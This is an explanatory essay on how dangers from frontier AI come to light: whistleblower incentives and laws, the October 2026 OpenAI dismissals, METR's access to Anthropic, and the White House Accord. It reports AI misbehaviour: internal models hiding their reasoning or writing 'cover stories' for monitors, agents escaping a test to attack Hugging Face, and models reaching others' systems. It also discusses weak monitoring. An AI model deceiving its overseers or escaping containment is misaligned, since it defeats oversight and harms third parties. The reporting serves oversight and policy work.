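Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they had nothing to say or because they had signed.

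After press coverage, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. Ordinary confidentiality terms stayed in place. These matter more for early warning because they cover the facts an employee has learned, not only their opinion of the company.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also wrote that whistleblower laws did little for them, because those laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

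Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was more skeptical at the time. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the press was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signers' letter may have been short on specifics because they had little to reveal or because they were bound by confidentiality, so its vagueness is weak evidence either way. Kokotajlo worked on governance, so he may not have seen much of the raw evidence himself.

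Employees who own shares in their company have a reason to keep quiet even without a gag clause. Someone whose savings are mostly in the company's stock loses money if a warning delays a product. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon gave up his equity when he quit Anthropic, which was then preparing to list on the stock market.

Employees who speak up may also risk their careers, a loss that is harder to value in money. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower protection, describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026. In the weeks before, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that her departure had nothing to do with this and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues can't tell who is right, but the colleagues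 will draw their own conclusions about what happens to people who object. Few companies train frontier models, so an employee with a reputation for making trouble loses access to a large share of the available jobs. An employee whose visa depends on the job may also have to leave the country.

Loyalty can also keep people silent, even those who care deeply about safety. The three dismissed researchers write that OpenAI was "much more than a job" and that its mission was central to their lives. Such employees often think they do more good inside the company than outside it. A safety researcher dismissed for reporting a doubtful sign would lose the access needed to spot the next one.

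Most signs of dangerous AI capability are ambiguous, unlike evidence of ordinary corporate wrongdoing. An accountant who finds a forged invoice knows that somebody has broken a rule and has a document to prove it. If an engineer finds a note in which an AI agent asks for a missing file, there is no clear rule that has been broken. Engineers who report every such sign also find that colleagues stop listening to them.

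Having more witnesses may not help as much as one would expect. Game theorists call the problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that *n* employees have seen the same sign and can't confer. Each of them values a report at *b*, whoever makes it, and the person who makes it pays a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. An employee who speaks gets *b* − *c* for certain. An employee who stays silent gets *b* for free, unless everyone else is silent too. If each stays silent with probability *q*, the two choices are equally attractive when

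*q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*,

and the chance that nobody speaks is then

*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If speaking up harms a witness half as much as a report benefits each of them, two witnesses both stay silent 25% of the time. Ten witnesses all stay silent 46% of the time, because each is more inclined to leave it to the others. If the harm rises to four fifths of the benefit, ten witnesses all stay silent 78% of the time.

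Real colleagues do talk to each other, and some care more than others, so the true chance of silence is probably lower. The model does help explain why employees like to warn in groups. Thirteen people signed the 2024 letter, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a 2026 petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. A company can hardly fire 394 people, so each signer risks little. But this only works for views that hundreds of people can share openly, not for a secret finding known to six people.

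### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted with three employees, Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The company said they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It also said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. After the three published their letter on 8 October, OpenAI added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

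The researchers give fuller accounts, though from their own side. The table combines their letter with statements quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026).

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
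| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing its rules |
| Mikita Balesni | Worked on the same investigation, and on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
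| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

All three also deny leaking a story about Astra's design to the news site *The Information*. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

OpenAI's public position on the outside contacts has been hard to follow. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the information went to an outside safety organisation. On 2 October, The Straits Times reported that the alleged violations included work with an external body that evaluates AI models. Forlini writes that a week later OpenAI did not link the firings to the researchers' communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

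Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. Many people who work on sensitive subjects routinely use disappearing messages, and so do people with something to hide. Once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the researchers can show whether they contained secrets.

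The public still does not know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, or which written rule they allegedly broke. Both sides could be sincere. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from what he shared, and OpenAI may have disagreed about which details were sensitive. OpenAI has a fair claim to decide which details are sensitive. If every employee with access to unreleased models could decide alone, the company would have no secrets and would probably give fewer outsiders access.

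Even so, the way OpenAI handled the dismissals seems likely to discourage useful warnings. Korbak says he was given a reason orally but nothing in writing, and a security guard then walked him out. Colleagues who had also been talking to METR could not learn from this what they must avoid. People who don't know exactly what is forbidden tend to avoid more than they need to, including some conversations the company would have allowed. The direct testimony that staff are now afraid comes from the three themselves and from campaigners such as Koch and his co-authors, who help whistleblowers and have a case to make. The House Democrats have asked OpenAI whether it dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups.

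The timing made matters worse because, as Koch points out, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord two days earlier in which companies committed to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. The three researchers ask the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would take OpenAI little effort and would help it enforce its own rules.

All three had been blunt in public for weeks beforehand. The Straits Times quotes a 10 September post in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%. The next day Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The company apparently tolerated these opinions, but by the researchers' accounts, two of the three lost their jobs over private exchanges with outside experts. If that is where the company draws the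 line, employees can share their fears publicly but can't tell outsiders what they have seen, which is the information an official needs far more when judging a particular model.

### Leaving, and talking without a name

Some employees speak up by resigning. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Others had resigned with similar warnings, but according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), this time prominent colleagues who had stayed at Anthropic openly agreed that the industry might be heading for disaster. That suggests they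 did not expect to lose their jobs for it. But Coxon's warning, as Huamani quotes it, was about the race between companies and the power of coming systems, so it gave officials no particular model or incident to investigate.

Joe Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, and Josh Engels, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, took a different route a few days later. Both joined METR to investigate cases in which AI systems stray from their instructions. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) recounts their interviews with NBC News, in which both called for more openness about such incidents. People like them know how developers keep their records and which questions to ask, and this may be worth more to the public than another general warning. But they have given up their direct view and, like METR's other staff, now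 see only what a developer agrees to show them.

Employees who want to keep their jobs and access can talk to journalists anonymously. In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

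Some of this is much more specific than the open letters. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, staff have seen behavior that undermines one of the main ways developers monitor their models, including the monitoring OpenAI introduced after July.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but it's hard to know how widely their views are shared. OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands of people, and those who talk to reporters are probably more worried than those who don't. Some of Mills's sources were outside the companies. The general worry does extend beyond dissidents, since Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Staff and management seem to disagree mostly about whether executives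 will act on the worry when doing so costs money.

Both companies answered that they would. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that it would. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if that hurt its own interests, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The Axios story also shows that the October dismissals did not silence everyone, since people were still talking less than eight weeks later. But an anonymous account in the press is a poor substitute for a report. Mills's readers learned that some models hide their reasoning, but not which models, in which tests, or how often. An official who wanted to act on the story would have had to ask the companies for those details.

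## Which laws protect an employee who reports a danger?

The law may protect an employee who takes a warning to an official instead of a journalist, but usually only if the company has broken a law. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer believes that a test environment won't contain the model her team is about to run in it. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and building a weak test environment is not in itself a crime. If she reports the problem and the company fires her, most American whistleblower law gives her little protection.

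No single federal law covers an AI company employee who reports a danger. One federal statute protects people who report dangers, but only if they work for the government. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may help employees of publicly traded companies, but according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the report must concern securities or shareholder fraud or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission rules. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, but New York's general whistleblower law also covers reports of dangers to public health and safety. Sayidali and colleagues concluded that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee if she had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body.

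### What California's SB 53 covers

California extended protection to some AI employees with SB 53, signed in September 2025. The law applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI. To know whether the law applied to her employer, an engineer at another company would first have to find out how much computing power it had used.

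The new law protects "covered employees", whom the statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a theft of model weights that causes harm, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. LawAI points out that a court could read the definition broadly enough to cover anyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to cover only part of the safety team. The engineer has a good case if her job is to secure test environments, but the law may not cover her if she writes test questions and happened to notice a hole in the network settings.

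The danger must also be large enough. A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

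A model that breaks out of a test and attacks another company fits the last two descriptions, but the harm may still be too small. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had predicted in early July 2026 exactly what the agents would do to Hugging Face. The agents killed nobody, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so even a perfectly accurate warning might not have qualified for protection. She would have had to argue that the same weakness could let a model do something much worse. That argument is reasonable but hard to quantify, and her job might depend on a judge accepting it.

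She has another route if the company is breaking the law. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a violation, including a violation of SB 53. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and it bars them from making materially false statements about those risks. If the framework promised sealed environments for tests of hacking ability, and this one wasn't sealed, the engineer could report the breach whatever her job title and without having to predict 50 deaths. It would help her to read the framework before she writes to anyone.

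Her protection also depends on whom she tells. The whistleblower section of SB 53, also on FindLaw, covers disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and that the law doesn't explicitly protect going public, even when the danger is imminent. Private evaluators are not on the list, so SB 53 would probably not have covered the conversations with METR and other safety organisations over which Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni say OpenAI dismissed them.

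Developers above the $500 million threshold must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses. Quarterly sharing can come too late for a problem like the engineer's. Only 60 days passed between the first known note on the agents' message board and the break-in at Hugging Face, so a report filed in May could have reached OpenAI's directors after the attack and still met the deadline.

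Good faith is enough to use the channel, but the law protects an employee from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation is real. LawAI notes that an employee who reports an honest hunch and is then identified may have no claim, and that nothing in the law explicitly stops a company from trying to find out who she is.

If the company punishes her, the rules of proof favour her. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can intervene before the case ends, and it must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to do so. If she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees. A large developer has more reason to fear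 her lawsuit than the state's fine, which is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of $500 million.

### Why the California law is so narrow

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments made fewer people eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a major set of Assembly amendments dates from 5 September 2025, weeks before the bill became law. In June, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the governor had requested, had named clear whistleblower protections as one way to make the industry more transparent.

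LawAI is critical of the law's limits overall, but it gives one argument for the narrow definition. The employees who manage the risk of critical incidents are probably the best judges of it, so their reports should be better informed. This seems right on average, and an attorney general's office with few AI specialists could easily be overwhelmed by poor reports. But that is a better reason to read those employees' reports first than to leave their colleagues unprotected. Officials can set aside any weak reports they receive, and a colleague without protection may be too afraid to send a good one.

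LawAI also criticises SB 53 for not protecting family members, as the EU's whistleblower directive does. In the San Francisco Bay Area, both partners in a couple often work in AI, so an engineer who reports a danger may fear for their partner's job as well as their own.

### What Congress has proposed

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover the engineer more clearly. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and it went to the committee responsible for labour. It would protect reports about three kinds of problem: violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo warning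 OpenAI's board about espionage would fit the second kind almost exactly.

The danger standard has no minimum number of deaths. It comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues write that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may report a danger. The engineer's job title wouldn't matter. She could go to a regulator, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, her boss, or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. If the company retaliated, she could complain to the Labor Department, and take the case to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, including one that sends disputes to private arbitration.

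In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company responded inadequately, and that no comparable law requires her to show the inadequate response. If an engineer writes to a senator before she tells her manager, the company has not yet failed to respond to her. If she tells her manager first and the company changes one firewall setting, its lawyers can call that an appropriate response.

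The problem may be a little smaller than they suggest, because the bill also protects someone who *reasonably believes* that the company's conduct meets the definition. The wording might do some good if it led employees to warn the company first, since the company can repair a test environment faster than a senator could get it repaired. But the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and an engineer deciding whether to report a danger can't wait years for the courts to define it.

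Gitau and colleagues name several other gaps:

- The bill covers violations of federal law only, so it would not protect someone who reports a breach of SB 53.
- It doesn't explicitly cover lost shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer earns $300,000 a year and wins her case a year after her dismissal. Double back pay comes to $600,000. If she also lost $2 million in shares that had not yet vested, she might not recover them, because the case law is unsettled.
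- It doesn't mention immigration status, which is a serious omission for an engineer whose visa depends on her job.
- It doesn't protect public disclosure, even after every other route has failed.
- It sets no fine for retaliation. They propose up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue per violation, which would be at least $5 million for any company above California's $500 million line.

They also want courts to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the company shows otherwise. This would help people like the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objections to a product launch. But it would also give an employee who expects to be fired for poor work a reason to file a report first. The company would have to pay some legal costs to rebut the presumption, and managers might become warier of employees who raise concerns.

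In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons tried a faster route by offering nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their amendment among more than 200 submitted on 24 June. It was "ordered to lie on the table", which means that senators could take it up but had not adopted it. The defence bill was apparently still under negotiation in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the armed services committees of both chambers.

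The third proposal, the Great American AI Act, is at an earlier stage. Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) presents it as a draft for comment before formal introduction. Its whistleblower section offers similar remedies but, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, covers only reports of violations of federal AI law. The engineer would again have to identify a violation, but she might find one because the draft would require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks.

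The draft could weaken protection for employees in California. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects SB 53 to be among the laws most affected. If SB 53's whistleblower section were blocked too, covered employees would lose their right to report a danger that breaks no law. A court might instead treat that section as employment law and leave it in force. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would block state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the draft also faces opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

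All three were still proposals in late August. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and has to start again.

### The same warning from a contractor

The person who doubts the test environment might instead be a red-teamer on a six-month contract. Developers often hire contractors for this work, so she may know more about the weakness than most permanent staff. The table compares her position with the engineer's.

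| Law | Status | Engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | Protected only if she reports a violation | Not protected |
| SB 53's protection for reporting dangers | In force | Unclear: depends on her duties and on how bad the escape could be | Not protected |
| New York's general whistleblower law | In force | Probably protected, if New York law governs her job | Probably protected, on the same condition |
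| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, or the defence bill amendment | Proposed | Probably protected, unclear if the company has made some response | The same, but unclear if an agency pays her |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Protected only if she reports a violation of federal AI law | The same |

In California the contractor has no protection even if the company is plainly breaking its own safety framework. LawAI thinks someone who works full time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that she is really an employee, but a six-month contract would make that harder. She would be better off in New York, where the general law covers contractors and can protect someone who reports a risk of significant harm to even one person.

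Grassley's bill explicitly includes current and former independent contractors. But it defines an employer as someone who pays a person to work for them. If a staffing agency pays a red-teamer, the developer may not count as her employer, and it could ask the agency to replace her if she reports a danger.

She could also ask a permanent employee to pass the warning on. To be protected in California, that colleague would need their own reasonable cause to believe the warning, and they may not have seen the evidence. Grassley's bill doesn't explicitly protect people who help someone else make a disclosure. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to close that gap too.

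## What do outside evaluators see, and whom may they tell?

Outside evaluators test a developer's models but work for another organisation, so the developer can't dismiss them over an unwelcome finding, as it could a contractor it pays. But it can decide what they see, limit what they publish, and stop inviting them.

Some private evaluators are small research organisations. METR studies how well models work without supervision and whether they might escape control, Apollo Research studies whether models deceive people, and SecureBio focuses on biological risks. The consulting firm Accenture now also does evaluation work for Anthropic. Governments have their own testers, mainly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

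### How far inside an evaluator gets

Outside evaluators have often received a finished model shortly before its release. They can try tests that the developer didn't think of. But by the time they find anything alarming, the developer's staff may have been using the model for weeks, and the developer has a launch date to meet.

A developer can also let evaluators read its internal documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could see what was withheld from the public. But documents are unlikely to reveal problems that the company has overlooked. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in an automatic filter related to chemical and biological weapons, which it had not noticed earlier. An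 evaluator who read the company's files during those months would presumably not have learned of the gap.

Since October 2026, a METR team has had much deeper access at Anthropic, which the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like access." EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants such evaluators to examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product, which would let them start much earlier.

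| Access | What the evaluator learns | What stays hidden | When it usually starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | How it does on the evaluator's own tests | Its training, its use by staff, any stronger internal model | Shortly before release |
| Internal documents | The company's evidence and reasoning | Whatever the company has overlooked or left out | After staff have begun using the model |
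| Employee-like access | What the company's own risk teams can see | Whatever the evaluators have no time to look at | In principle, during training |

Time is a serious limit for six people. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company describes scanning roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet. If each of the six METR employees read 100 transcripts a day for 250 working days, they would get through 150,000 in a year, or 0.03% of that total. The chance that a random sample of *n* transcripts includes at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in a share *p* of them is

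1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a model does something odd in one transcript in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including an example. But Anthropic's scan found only four break-ins, and if each took up a single transcript, a year of random reading would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of them. Evaluators can learn about a model's common behavior by reading samples, but they need automatic searches to find rare events, and the developer has usually designed those searches. In this case, Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

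### Who pays, who edits, and who may hear

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. Developers and evaluators rarely publish their contracts, so much of what the public knows about the terms comes from statements METR attaches to its reports.

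Those terms have recently changed. METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 20 October under an older arrangement, which let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto it. Anthropic did neither. According to EconoTimes, the new arrangement gives Anthropic no veto and lets it require redactions only within predefined categories of sensitive information. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of these categories.

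METR can also tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, outside readers couldn't tell a report based on little evidence from one whose best evidence Anthropic had removed.

The right proved useful within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR reported that redactions in its February and March pilot with four developers had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

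In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The public learned this on 5 November, nearly four months later.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally, because it had access to the private version of the risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described a speed-up from AI that was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that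 one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but readers would hardly have guessed how close to two that estimate was.

Developers have some reason to be careful with what they share, because an evaluator that holds secrets from several competing developers is an attractive target. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

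It is less clear whether an evaluator may take a finding to a government without being asked. Officials can read whatever METR publishes. They can also invite it to speak, as the House science committee did on 15 September for a briefing on loss-of-control incidents that also included Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face. The hard case is a finding the developer has redacted. A confidentiality agreement normally covers disclosures to officials too, unless it makes an exception for them, and an evaluator that broke one would risk being sued and losing its access. California's SB 53 would probably not help, because its whistleblower section protects certain employees of the developer. A subpoena can usually override a private contract, but officials have to know roughly what they are looking for before they issue one.

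### METR's October 2026 review

In its second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic assessed the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions while doing important work (misalignment in high-stakes settings). It rated the risk of catastrophe from this as "low", up from its previous rating of "very low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims. Among them are that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows of should do little harm, and that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all its behaviour. The report also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment. It concentrates on Mythos 5 and on Model 2, the stronger model that Anthropic uses internally.

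Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of this report, and checked Anthropic's reasoning without testing the models again. After Anthropic gave them feedback, they clarified some wording and improved part of their method, but did not change any conclusion.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker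 than the public evidence suggested.

The reasoning is more worrying than the verdict. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough damage, the reassurance lasts only until the company trains a more capable one. Good monitoring could make a more capable model safer, but the reviewers had come to trust monitoring less.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, heads his discussion "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". An official reading quickly might remember only that METR affirmed the risk is low, and forget that it questioned the methodology.

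Readers outside the company also have to take the point about monitoring on trust, because they know that some examples changed the reviewers' minds but not what happened in them or how much weaker the monitoring is. An official could at least ask Anthropic for the examples, but only because METR disclosed that they exist.

Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing criticism it could have blocked. But a review that called the risk high would have hurt it much more, so its restraint here is weak evidence about whether it would allow such a review. METR also had reasons to be gentle, as it had acknowledged after its Hugging Face investigation.

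In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict on Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its original review together with an updated one that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so an evaluator can evidently get a company to fix its reasoning.

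In May, October and November, METR agreed that the risk was low but found serious faults in how Anthropic had assessed it. The risk may have been low each time, or it may be easier for an evaluator to criticise a company's argument than to contradict its conclusion, especially when the company has far more information. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and they would learn much more from a case in which METR thought the risk was high.

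The October review also came too late to affect the first use of the models it covered. Anthropic's assessment described the situation in July, when staff were already using Model 2. METR could publish its doubts three months later, but it had no power to make Anthropic improve its monitoring or restrict a model in the meantime.

### The White House Accord

External auditors may soon be common. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document, on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

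- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

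The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and by then should also have formed its internal team and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to convene the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

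The commitments are voluntary and create no new regulatory requirements, so a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment but no fine. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

A bigger weakness for early warning is that the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. None of the four layers requires anyone to tell a government, the public or a potential victim. Suppose an auditor discovers that a company's test environments leak. The company could receive the report, disagree with it and carry on, and still have met the accord's terms on hiring and hearing an auditor. It would have broken its promise to fix problems, but probably only the auditor and a few people at the company would know.

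The auditor's task is also narrower than looking for signs of danger, since an auditor may check whether a warning system works without ever looking at what triggered it. Still, the first layer covers training as well as deployment, so a diligent auditor should see some evidence before a model is finished.

### Whether voluntary audits are worth having

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. An evaluator can see the secret material and tell the public what follows from it. Amodei also regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise by developers to slow down, since rivals will not trust each other's promises. His proposal, quoted by Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, includes reporting incidents among the evaluators' tasks, but the quoted passage does not specify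 who would receive the reports.

The best evidence that voluntary scrutiny can work is an incident that Anthropic found while preparing to share transcripts with METR. In August, while assembling them, Anthropic came across a batch that its July search for break-ins had missed. It scanned the batch and found that in January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to someone else's system. This fourth incident was older than the three Anthropic had already disclosed, and it had gone unrecognised for about seven months. The discovery prompted the much larger search of 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious.

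Gyges nevertheless thinks that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. He argues that its staff are too close to the people they assess, and quotes METR's statement that some of them "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". He objects to METR's free use of models, which is worth a great deal of money even if METR would never sell it. He also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees; Anthropic has thousands, and can end the arrangement at any time.

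For early warning, Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is probably a more serious problem than METR's ties to the company, although Gyges considers the ties his most serious objection and that power his least. Close ties might soften METR's judgement, but they did not stop it from publishing several unflattering reviews. An evaluator that has lost its access can't see the next sign, and a company is most likely to withdraw access when it has something to hide. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners fails for the same reason, because a bank can't send its examiners away.

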